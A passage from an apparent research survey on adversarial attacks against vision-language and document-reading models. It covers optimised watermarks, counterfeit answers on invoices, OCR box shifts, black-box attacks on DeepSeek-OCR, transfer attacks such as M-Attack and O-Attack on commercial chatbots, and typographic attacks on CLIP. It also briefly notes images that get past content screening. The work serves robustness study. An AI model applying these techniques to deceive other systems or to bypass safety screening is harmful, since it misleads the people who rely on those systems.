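| Plain watermark | 4.01% | 8.90% | 5.68% | 7.40% |
| Watermark with random noise | 5.21% | 8.29% | 5.98% | 8.37% |
| WASP | 96.81% | 71.93% | 58.31% | 55.87% |

The noise control used the same strokes and changed them by about as much as WASP did, but in random directions. It was hardly more harmful than the plain watermark, so neither the covered text nor the strength of the change explains the failures. The failures do not depend on the judge either, because the share of exact matches with the reference answers on DocVQA fell from 86.5% to 2.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 85.4% to 18.3% on InternVL2.5. Some wrong answers were plausible in form, such as Qwen2.5-VL's "100,000,000 pounds" for a page where the right figure was 26,761.

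Qwen2.5-VL was the most robust of the four models against Xu and colleagues' plain watermarks, but the weaker of the two models tested against WASP. A model's robustness to ordinary watermarks therefore does not reliably predict its robustness to optimised ones. The watermark's wording also mattered less once the attacker could optimise its pixels. On InternVL2.5, rectangles covering as much of the page as the word "confidential" succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the word itself, a difference within the margin of error.

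The mark can work even when it lies mostly outside the text. In a further test on 200 pages, Han and colleagues placed the words mainly over text or mainly over background. On Qwen2.5-VL, background marks succeeded 99.1% of the time and text marks 96.6%. On InternVL2.5, background marks succeeded 21.6% of the time and text marks 64.1%. Han and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen2.5-VL relates all parts of the page to each other while encoding it, which could let a disturbance in the background spread to the text, whereas InternVL2.5 encodes each tile separately. The two models differ in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

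Fifteen volunteers each looked at 200 pages and said whether they could read all the original text and numbers. They said yes for 98.4% of the pages with a plain watermark, and for 97.9% and 97.6% of those altered to attack Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, respectively. They did not have to copy out any text, so the study measures how readable the pages seemed. They also weren't asked whether the watermark looked odd, and someone who could read the page easily might still notice the mottled lettering.

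Attackers must compute a separate watermark for every page, which took about 17 minutes per page for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 for InternVL2.5. The watermarks also lose much of their effect on other models. Those computed on the 8-billion-weight InternVL2.5 caused errors on 50.1% of questions in a smaller version of the same model, compared with 12.1% for a plain watermark. In Qwen2.5-VL, they caused errors on only 11.4% of questions, compared with 5.2% for a plain watermark.

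When Han and colleagues shrank the page, limiting its longer side to between 1,280 and 1,920 pixels, the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 97.6% to 17–25%. Marks optimised for several sizes at once raised it again to 23–41%. Shrinking protected InternVL2.5 less, with the attack still succeeding 49–67% of the time.

### Breaking the layout instead of the letters

Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, which converts pages into structured text in two stages. It first finds the blocks on a page and identifies what each contains, then crops the blocks and reads them one by one. The researchers measured error as the edit distance between the output and the correct text, scaled from 0 (perfect) to 1 (entirely wrong). Over 1,557 pages, the average error was 0.064 with a plain watermark and 0.839 with WASP.

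To find out which stage had failed, the researchers took about 200 pages and combined the layout decisions from one version of each page with the content from the other.

| Layout decisions from | Content from | Text error |
|---|---|---|
| attacked page | attacked page | 0.847 |
| clean page | attacked page | 0.072 |
| attacked page | clean page | 0.843 |

MinerU2.5 read the attacked pixels almost perfectly when given the clean layout, but failed even on clean pixels when given the attacked layout, because the wrong regions or none had been cut out. The attacked layout was empty on 37 pages, and on average its blocks covered 41% of the content instead of 90%. The swap is good evidence that the attacked layout caused these failures, but it does not show that the reading stage is robust. WASP optimised the watermark only against the layout stage, and an attack aimed at the reading stage might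 also succeed.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, found a similar weakness without optimising any pixels. They drew thin marks across lines and block boundaries, covering about 0.11% of the page, and compared them with erased patches of nearly the same area. They then had a language model answer 975 questions from the output of two document parsers:

| Change to the page | Area changed | Correct answers, MinerU | Correct answers, PP-StructureV3 |
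|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| small erasure | 0.10% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| thin marks | 0.11% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| large erasure | 16.61% | 38.8% | 38.4% |

A thin mark can make a parser skip a line and join the text above that line to the text below it. In a version of MinerU with separate layout and recognition models, the output lacked the answer to 13.7% of the questions after the thin marks and 1.1% after the small erasure. The evidence is more limited for parsers built on a vision-language model. On 80 pages parsed by PaddleOCR-VL, which is one such parser, thin marks again damaged more blocks than the erasure did, but the effect on the answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

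### Choosing the answer to a known question

WASP makes a model fail but doesn't control its output. *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to produce a chosen answer to a specific question. It assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and the exact wording of the question. The second assumption, at least, is realistic, since an automatic invoice system may use the same question for every document.

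They attacked two small models that answer questions directly from the page image, Pix2Struct and Donut. For Pix2Struct, using projected gradient descent to raise the probability of the target answer was enough. On Donut, the loss for this objective stopped improving before the model gave the target answer, so they switched to the loss that Show-and-Fool had used for captions, with the margin set to zero. This loss ignores every target token that already has the highest score.

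The test set had 1,000 invoice documents with five questions each. With changes of up to 8/255 over the whole page, the attack made Pix2Struct give the target answer nearly every time. Donut gave it just under 80% of the time, with changes of up to 32/255 and five times as many attack steps. Pintore and colleagues also tried changing only a square in the bottom right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side, which covers about 1.6% of an A4 page. Pixels in the square could change by up to 96/255. This attack worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

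The targets were "No Answer", "Unclear", "Retry", "Try later" and "I won't tell you". The attack used them in order, so the single-answer test apparently always aimed for "No Answer". Pintore and colleagues write that the method extends to any string, including a false amount on an invoice, but they report no success rates for amounts. In earlier attacks on visual question answering, success sometimes depended heavily on the target answer, so the rate for a false amount could be quite different.

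Controlling several answers on one page was much harder. A trial counted as a success only if every answer matched its target, and the success rate on Donut was already close to zero with two questions. The altered pages also had little effect on questions that the attacker had not included. This is partly an advantage for a forger, because the model still answers questions about the rest of the invoice correctly. But the model may also answer correctly if the question is slightly different from the attacker's, whereas a WASP page causes wrong answers to nearly every question about it.

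Pintore and colleagues also ran an untargeted version with a single gradient step and reported high success for one question. They counted any answer that differed from the correct one as a success, but the models had scored only 51 and 41 out of 100 on these invoices before the attack. Some of the successes were therefore probably errors the models would have made anyway.

### Shifting the boxes that OCR returns

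Many companies still run OCR first and pass the result to a second model. LayoutLMv3, for example, receives the words, the page image, and a box marking the position of each piece of text. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) altered all three inputs in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*.

They limited how far a box could move by requiring its overlap with the original to stay at 0.6 or above. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If a box 100 pixels wide moves 25 pixels to the right, the boxes share 75 pixels of width and together cover 125, which gives exactly 0.6. A box can therefore shift by up to a quarter of its width or height.

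Some attacks moved the boxes at random. Others used projected gradient descent on the vectors that represent the text and its position, and a small extra network converted the altered vectors back into boxes. The table gives the fall in LayoutLMv3's F1 score for extracting fields from FUNSD, a set of scanned forms, when each box held a whole line of text. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false findings.

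| What changes | Random shifts | Optimised shifts |
|---|---|---|
| boxes | 7.94 | 13.32 |
| boxes and the pixels in them | 16.24 | 13.24 |
| boxes and text | 16.55 | 22.78 |
| boxes, pixels and text | 28.91 | 29.18 |

The full attack, which changed everything, did the most damage, but optimisation added almost nothing to it on these forms. When the pixels moved along with the boxes, optimised shifts did less damage than random ones, so the claim that they consistently beat random shifts doesn't hold here. It holds up better on two sets of receipts, where the optimised full attack lowered scores by about five points more than the random version. Optimisation also mattered more when the boxes could barely move. With a minimum overlap of 0.9, random shifts of the boxes alone lowered the score on the forms by 0.54 points, while optimised shifts lowered it by 6.50.

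The damage depended on the task. In document question answering, randomly shifting the boxes lowered LayoutLMv3's score by only 0.10 points, while replacing a tenth of the characters lowered it by 34.50. A model can still find an answer that is in the wrong place on the page, but garbled characters prevent it from copying a name correctly.

It is less clear who could carry out this attack. The boxes and transcript pass between programs, and someone who submits a document controls neither directly. An attacker would need to break into the connection between the programs or find a change to the page that makes the OCR system return the shifted boxes. Nguyen Tien and Le tested neither route, so their figures are better evidence of LayoutLMv3's sensitivity to OCR errors than of the danger from a forged page.

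### Attacking DeepSeek-OCR through its output text

All the optimised attacks described so far used the model's weights. Sun and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who can only send pages to DeepSeek-OCR and read the text it returns. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) reports that the model reaches about 97% precision when a page has at most ten text tokens per image token. According to *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), part of this accuracy comes from the model's knowledge of language. In an example with random text, DeepSeek-OCR recognised hardly any words correctly, while PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, still read most of them.

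The attack lowers a loss $L$ step by step. Sun and colleagues based $L$ on the string-similarity ratio from the introduction, written here as $\rho$. For an untargeted attack, $L$ is $\rho$ between the new transcript and the original. For a targeted attack, $L$ is $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ compares the new transcript with the text the attacker wants.

The attacker cannot compute the gradient of this loss, so the attack estimates it from pairs of queries. It draws $q$ random patterns $u_i$, each with a random value for every pixel, and submits the page once with a little of the pattern added and once with the same amount subtracted:

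$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x'+h u_i)-L(x'-h u_i)}{2h}\,u_i.$$

The number $h$ sets the strength of the pattern. The estimate points along the pattern if adding it raises the loss, and in the opposite direction if adding it lowers the loss.

In an invented example, the page has only two pixels and $h$ is 1. The first pattern is (0.5, −1.2). The loss is 0.90 with the pattern added and 0.94 with it subtracted, so the slope is −0.02 and the pattern contributes (−0.010, 0.024). The second pattern is (1.1, 0.3), with losses of 0.97 and 0.91, so its slope is 0.03 and it contributes (0.033, 0.009). The average of the two contributions is (0.0115, 0.0165). Both numbers are positive, so the attack darkens both pixels to lower the loss. It then brings any pixel whose total change exceeds the budget back within it.

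Sun and colleagues estimated the gradient from four patterns per step, and such an estimate becomes less accurate as the page image gets larger. For a smooth loss, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is typically around $\sqrt{q/d}$, where $q$ is the number of patterns and $d$ is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, so the cosine is about 0.001 and the estimated direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient. Twenty such steps cannot be expected to achieve what 250 exact gradient steps did for WASP.

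The loss isn't smooth either, because the transcript changes in jumps. If both versions of a page yield the same text, the pattern contributes nothing. Stronger patterns are more likely to change the text and to survive the JPEG compression that Sun and colleagues applied before each query, but they give a less accurate estimate of the loss near the current page.

The untargeted pilot, which had a budget of 8/255, did not reach the success threshold on any of its nine pages. The targeted attacks also failed. Attempts to change a few characters in an important field on Chinese pages left the transcript unchanged. On a demonstration page, the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151 but never included the requested phrase.

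These failures don't show that DeepSeek-OCR is robust. Nobody has reported a white-box attack on it for comparison, and the search may have been too weak. The repetition loop on another demonstration page is just as hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues had not yet run controls with random noise, blur and plain JPEG compression, or submitted the same clean page repeatedly to see how much the output varies by itself, so any slight damage to that page might be enough to trigger the loop.

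### Why "pay 700" counts as nearly correct

String similarity is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose a page says "pay 100" and the model transcribes it as "pay 700". Each text has seven characters. The matching blocks are "pay", with the space after it, and "00", six characters in all, so

$$\rho = \frac{2 \times 6}{7 + 7} = 0.86.$$

The sum has risen sevenfold, but the score is far above the 0.05 that Sun and colleagues required for a success. On a full page, one wrong digit would hardly lower the score. If a model transcribes a page with two equally long columns perfectly but puts the right column first, the score may drop to about 0.5 because the matching blocks cover only one of the columns. A harmless change of order can therefore lower the score much more than a false payment does.

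An untargeted search that follows the score therefore tends to produce loops, omissions and gibberish, which a user would notice at once. The errors that cost money barely change the score. Character error rate, which Sun and colleagues planned to report as a separate check on quality, has the same weakness because it counts a wrong digit as just one wrong character.

For targeted attacks, the problem is that the loss can be very small from the start. If a page has 4,000 characters and the attacker wants to change one digit, the original transcript already has a similarity of 0.99975 to the target, so the loss starts at 0.00025. Sun and colleagues counted a targeted attack as successful only if it cut the starting loss by 95%. In this example, the output would have to match the target exactly, because a single wrong character anywhere on the page would leave more than 5% of the starting loss.

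They also planned to check whether the chosen field contains the chosen text. That test would detect "pay 700" and would not depend on the order of the columns. However, it would be of little use in guiding the search, because the result is always "no" until the attack succeeds.

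## Perturbed images that transfer to commercial multimodal models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their vision-language models private, so an attacker cannot compute gradients. Estimating gradients from the output text had little success against DeepSeek-OCR. Most attacks on closed models are therefore transfer attacks, usually with versions of CLIP as the surrogates. One such attack made GPT-4o describe a different picture in 95 of 100 attempts, its developers reported in 2025. A rival group tried the same attack on GPT-5.4 in 2026 and measured a 29% success rate, though the two groups also defined success differently.

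### Aiming at another picture

CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, and its training gives a photograph and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used these vectors to aim an attack. They moved the vector of the altered photograph towards that of a target caption $t$ or a target photograph $x_t$:

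$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta), \psi(t)\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta), \phi(x_t)\big).$$

Aiming the perturbation at a target photograph transferred better, and most later attacks use this approach. Aafaq and colleagues had already used target photographs to control captioners, but they had access to the victim's own encoder. Here the attacker doesn't know the victim's encoder and hopes it will respond to the perturbation as CLIP does. If it does, the closed model may describe a picture of a butterfly as, say, a man asleep among cats. The attacker can choose the scene but not the exact wording, which Show-and-Fool could control.

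The method hardly worked on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It succeeded on at most 2 of 100 images with any of the three CLIP encoders they used as surrogates.

### Why a perturbation may work only on its surrogate

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe two conditions that a perturbation must meet to transfer. It must change the output of the victim's image encoder, which may differ from the surrogate in design and training data. That change must then persist through the victim's language model and alter the answer.

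They compared which parts of a picture different models attend to. For each model they selected the 20% of image patches that received the most attention, then divided the number of patches two models had in common by the number selected by either. This overlap was 0.095 for a small CLIP encoder and SigLIP, another image-text encoder, and 0.112 for a larger CLIP encoder and the full LLaVA model. Two random selections would score about 0.111, so these models agreed no more than chance would predict. Attention is an imperfect guide to which parts of an image a model uses, but the result suggests why a perturbation fitted to one encoder may miss the parts that matter to another.

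Image patches that CLIP links to a caption matched LLaVA's attention better, at 0.223. Hiding them also removed more of the key words from LLaVA's description than hiding random patches did. Zhang and colleagues therefore concentrate the perturbation in these patches. Their perturbation budget is an average over the image, so individual pixels may change by more than the budget.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, computed perturbations on a nearly featureless picture, the average of a whole dataset, and added them to real photographs. These perturbations worked on the surrogate, the CLIP encoder used to compute them. On ALBEF and TCL, two image-text models of a different design, they lost more of their effect than perturbations computed on real photographs. Part of the gradient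 used to compute perturbations therefore seems to reflect biases specific to the surrogate rather than the content of the picture. Their proposed attack estimates this part from the featureless picture at every step and subtracts it.

### M-Attack: matching random crops

Li and colleagues first examined failed attacks. When an older attack missed its target, the closed model sometimes described the image vaguely, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract". This happened in 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o, depending on the attack, and in 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had detected the perturbation but could not identify what it was meant to show.

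Their own method, M-Attack, changes the matching step. In each round it cuts a random piece out of the altered image, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the piece to full size. It treats the target photograph in the same way and compares the two on three CLIP encoders:

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\Big(\phi_j\big(C(x+\delta)\big),\; \phi_j\big(C'(x_t)\big)\Big).$$

$C$ and $C'$ are the random crops, which change in every round. The attack takes 300 steps up the gradient of this average, usually changing each pixel value by one brightness level per step, within the same budget of 16/255.

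Without cropping, the attack can find a pattern that resembles the target only to the surrogate encoders and only at one size and position. Cropping moves and rescales the pattern in every round, which favours shapes that resemble the target wherever they appear. Two of Li and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. Matching whole images produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the closed models. Random rotation, which also moves the picture, helped far more than random colour changes.

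Success also fell by about 40% when Li and colleagues used only one encoder instead of three. The three encoders divide a picture into patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. The small patches contribute fine detail, and the large ones preserve the overall shape. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, found that cropping and resizing also improved untargeted attacks between CLIP, ALBEF and TCL, so the benefit is not limited to M-Attack.

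### How M-Attack reached 95%

Li and colleagues scored each attack by having the victim model describe the altered image and the target photograph. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. They also labelled each target by hand with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many appeared in the description of the altered image.

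| Victim | Judge's score above 0.3 | At least one keyword | At least half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle refers to OpenAI's models and the loosest measure. On GPT-4o, about half the descriptions contained at least half of the target's keywords, and about one in eight contained them all. The attack could be good enough for someone who only needs the model to report a cake, but it would usually fail for someone who needs it to report a particular child eating a particular cake.

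The attack's success rate, as scored by the judge, also depended on the perturbation limit. At 8/255 it was 82% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at 4/255 it was 26% and 1%.

### O-Attack: late layers and agreement between surrogates

M-Attack compares images only at the encoders' final layer. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this ties the perturbation too closely to the surrogates. They compared layers using CKA, which is high when two layers arrange the same pictures in a similar way. By this measure, some late layers before the final one in their largest CLIP encoder were more similar to InternVL's encoder than the final layers were to each other.

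Their method, O-Attack, therefore matches several late layers at once. It uses the last 15 image layers of the largest CLIP encoder and the last four of each smaller one, on the same three encoders as M-Attack. Each of its 300 steps works as follows:

1. Take ten random crops of the altered image and ten of the target photograph.
2. Run them through the three encoders while switching off a small random share of the internal signals, a technique called dropout. The upper limit on this share rises slowly during the attack.
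3. Compare each pair of crops at every chosen layer, and average over the layers. This gives 30 scores, one for each combination of encoder and crop.
4. Compare the altered crops with captions as well. This score rises with similarity to a caption of the target and falls with similarity to a caption of the original.
5. Change the pixels to raise the average scores and reduce the disagreement among them.

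With $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v^2$ for the mean and variance of the image scores, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ for those of the caption scores, the attack maximises

$$\mu_v - \lambda_v\sigma_v^2 + \alpha\,(\mu_t - \lambda_t\sigma_t^2).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three encoders and another scores 0.7 on all three. Both average 0.7, but the first has a variance of 0.08 and the second has zero variance. With $\lambda_v = 1$ their values are 0.62 and 0.70, so the second ranks higher under the attack's objective. An unknown fourth encoder may well resemble the one that the first perturbation failed to fool.

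Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had already aligned intermediate layers in *SGHA-Attack*. They also replaced the single target photograph with a weighted mix of generated pictures of the same subject, so that the perturbation didn't depend on the peculiarities of one photograph.

### Results on ten models

Nie and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target photographs from MSCOCO and limited the perturbation to 16/255. They counted an attack as successful if a language-model judge scored the two descriptions above 0.5. For comparison, they ran six older attacks, including M-Attack, its successor M-Attack-V2, and MPCAttack, which adds two non-CLIP surrogates.

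| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 79.6% | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 51.4% | 45.5% | 64.6% |
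| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 83.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 53.6% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 46.3% | 47.2% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 77.1% |

O-Attack came first on all ten models, but it beat the best older attack by less than seven percentage points on seven of them. Most of its average lead comes from GPT-5.4, Step 3.7 and MiniMax M3.

Nie and colleagues' description of all ten models as "frontier commercial" is somewhat overstated. Their paper describes Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5 as open-weight, so an attacker could compute gradients on those four directly. The "Gemini 3.1" they tested is the small Flash-Lite version. It is unclear which Grok model they tested, because the results name Grok 4.3 but the only Grok model in the list of exact identifiers is Grok 4.1 Fast.

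They also tried smaller budgets on six of the models. O-Attack's average success fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. M-Attack's fell from 39.7% to 29.7% and 12.2% at the same budgets. The results for individual models at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests they come from 100 image pairs instead of 1,000.

The same seems true of the tests that removed parts of O-Attack. Average success was 71.2% without the gradual dropout and 64.2% without the captions. Changing only the dropout schedule lowered it from 81.4% to between 72.7% and 75.8%, almost as much as removing the gradual dropout. Either the method depends on one narrow setting or the smaller sample of pairs was somewhat harder, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

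The attack took about four minutes per image on a single consumer graphics card. A version with three crops per step took 86 seconds and still averaged 71.7% on the six models.

### What a score above 0.5 means

Under the judge's instructions, descriptions with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details score 0.5 to 0.7, and texts that share only a general theme score 0.3 to 0.5. If M-Attack's judge used a similar scale, Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 also counted these looser matches as successes.

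The weakest attack in Nie and colleagues' comparison succeeded on 0.6% of pairs on average, so unrelated descriptions that pass by chance add very little to the rates in the table.

A more serious problem is that a description can pass while showing traces of the original image. The judge is instructed to give a high score when one text contains extra information that does not contradict the other. In one example, the original showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. In another, the original was a toy fire engine and the target showed geese on water. Gemini called the altered image a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure. A judge could reasonably accept either description as close to the target, though Gemini's also indicated that something was wrong with the picture.

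O-Attack's perturbations contain recognisable outlines of the target, and they change the average pixel value by about nine of the 255 brightness steps. A viewer who noticed a faint goose over the fire engine might also call the image a composite, which would make the model's answer less of an error. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues report testing whether people noticed the changes, and Nie and colleagues report no comparison of the judge's scores with human ratings.

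### Why M-Attack's 95% became 29%

The higher threshold explains part of the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, but it cannot plausibly explain all of it. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack's average similarity score was 0.325, and 29.1% of scores were above 0.5. These figures limit how many scores could have passed the old threshold of 0.3. If the scores above 0.5 averaged 0.7, they contributed $0.291 \times 0.7 = 0.204$ to the average. The remaining 0.121 allows at most another 40% of scores to exceed 0.3, so M-Attack's success rate under the old rule would be no more than about 70%, well short of 95%. Even if every score above 0.5 were barely above it, the limit would be 89%.

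The result is different for Google's models. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, M-Attack's average score was 0.419 and its success rate was 38.2%. By the same calculation, the success rate could have been as high as 89% under the old rule, so the new threshold alone could explain the drop from 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Claude shows the opposite trend, with the newer model easier to fool. M-Attack succeeded on 37% of images with Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the loose rule and on 42.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, even under the strict rule.

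*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) offers a cleaner test of whether OpenAI's models became more robust, because it used the same method on two generations. Its attack altered photographs and their captions with ALBEF as the surrogate, then asked the victim whether each pair matched. The success rates were:

| Victim | Smallest version (nano) | Next size up (mini) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72.8% | 72.4% |
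| GPT-5 | 34.6% | 49.5% |

Three older attacks also did much worse on the GPT-5 versions. Because the attacker changed the captions as well, some "no" answers may have been correct, but that would not explain the difference between model generations.

Comparisons between papers can also mislead because each group runs its rivals' attacks itself. Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 42% for an older attack, AnyAttack, on GPT-4o and 23% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nie and colleagues measured 2.3% on GPT-5.4 and 1.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the average scores were so low that the threshold cannot explain the drop for either model family. It is odd that Claude became much harder to fool with AnyAttack but easier to fool with M-Attack. Differences in how the two groups ran AnyAttack may be part of the reason.

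So the reported success rate against OpenAI's models fell because the measure became stricter and the models became harder to fool with that attack. The models' improvement was specific to older attacks, since O-Attack raised success on GPT-5.4 to 77.2% with the same surrogates and budget.

### Questions instead of descriptions

A perturbed image that changes a model's description might still allow the model to answer specific questions correctly. Nie and colleagues tested this by perturbing 300 photographs from VQA v2, each toward another photograph from the same collection, and asking six models questions about the originals. The scores give partial credit for less common answers.

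| Victim | Unaltered image | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6 | 35.9 | 21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.6 | 42.3 | 22.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2 | 22.4 | 14.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.8 | 36.7 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5 | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| Average | 60.7 | 29.3 | 16.1 |

M-Attack halved the average score, although it had made a nearly identical set of six models describe the target in only about 40% of cases. An attack can therefore fail to make a model describe the target and still impair its reading of the original image. Success rates for descriptions understate the harm to people who rely on correct answers.

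An average of 16.1 is also lower than a model might score by guessing. Sheng and colleagues found that a BERT model given only the questions scored 39.5 on VQA v2, though it had been trained on that benchmark's answers and the commercial models may not have been. The attacked models most likely answered about the planted scene or replied that the object in the question was not there.

Nie and colleagues also found that such images can get past commercial models that screen pictures for harmful content.

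### More reasoning does not help reliably

In 2025, M-Attack's success rate was almost the same whether or not a commercial model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, though such reasoning might help detect a picture that makes no sense. The rate was 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35% on its reasoning version. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rates were 78% and 81%. Li and colleagues suggest that the paired models share similar vision components and reason only in text. The reasoning would then start from whatever the image encoder produced, such as a sleeping man in place of the butterfly.

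Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five reasoning levels, from none to extra high. More reasoning did not consistently lower O-Attack's success rate on either model. On GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at the high setting. In one example, the model correctly described the original image without reasoning but described the target image after reasoning at length.

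They conclude that reasoning can even amplify the errors, but the evidence for this is weak. If the percentages come from 100 images, as the round numbers suggest, the rise is six images, which could easily be chance. Their finding that reasoning doesn't reliably protect the models is better supported, because it holds for both models and agrees with the results from 2025.

### The models of late 2026

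*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests its attack, IAU-FOA, on the newest target models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With 1,000 image pairs per model, IAU-FOA had an average success rate of 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for MPCAttack, the best older attack on average.

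As in the O-Attack study, OpenAI's models resisted older attacks but not the newer one, IAU-FOA. It beat the better of two older attacks by about 30 percentage points on each GPT-5.6 model, but by only 7.3 points on Claude Opus 5 and 9.9 on Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Luna, it raised the success rate from 25.0% to 55.7%.

Both studies tested MPCAttack, so its results allow a rough comparison of the victim models. Three of the five newer models are OpenAI's. Weighting Nie and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the same proportions gives 57%, compared with 45.2% on the newer five. The newer models seem somewhat more resistant to this attack, although the two groups may have run or scored it differently. Neither study tested the other's new method, so it is unclear whether IAU-FOA or O-Attack is stronger.

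In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the attacker uses the victim model's responses to guide the attack, so it is not a pure transfer attack. The researchers tested the finished images in the ordinary browser versions of chatbots, with examples that include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one example, all three described an altered image of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The examples show that an altered image can still fool a model after a normal upload, but they are a handful of selected cases and don't measure how often this happens.

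Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkLLM*, removed the need to optimise each image. They trained a small language model on many CLIP surrogates to turn a written instruction into a perturbation. The perturbation is universal because it depends on the instruction, not the photograph. They tested the method on open models and on versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Nearly all these figures come from researchers who were presenting a new attack and chose the comparisons themselves. None of the studies reports results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced in September 2026. The results for Claude give reason not to assume that a newer model will be more robust, and those for GPT-5.4 show that a model that resists last year's attack may not resist the next one.

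## Text placed or hidden in an image

Text in an image can mislead a vision-language model even when the model processes the rest of the image correctly, because these models also learn to read signs, labels and screenshots. The text may misdescribe the scene and cause a wrong answer, or it may contain an instruction that the model follows. An attacker can write the text openly or hide it so that it appears only after software shrinks the image.

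### The apple labelled "iPod"

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put a paper label with the handwritten word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. OpenAI, where they worked, said it needs "no more technology than pen and paper". When they overlaid "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP scored "iPod" at 95.5% and "meerkat" at 0.2%.

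OpenAI researchers traced the weakness to units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in any form, so the written name of an object can affect the model much as the object itself does. One unit responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Dollar signs added to a photograph of a poodle activated this unit, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

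These errors also depend on the labels CLIP can choose from. CLIP picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's, and if no label describes an apple with a note reading "iPod" on it, both "apple" and "iPod" are partly right. Better-worded labels make these errors much rarer, so the image vector evidently holds information about both the fruit and the note.

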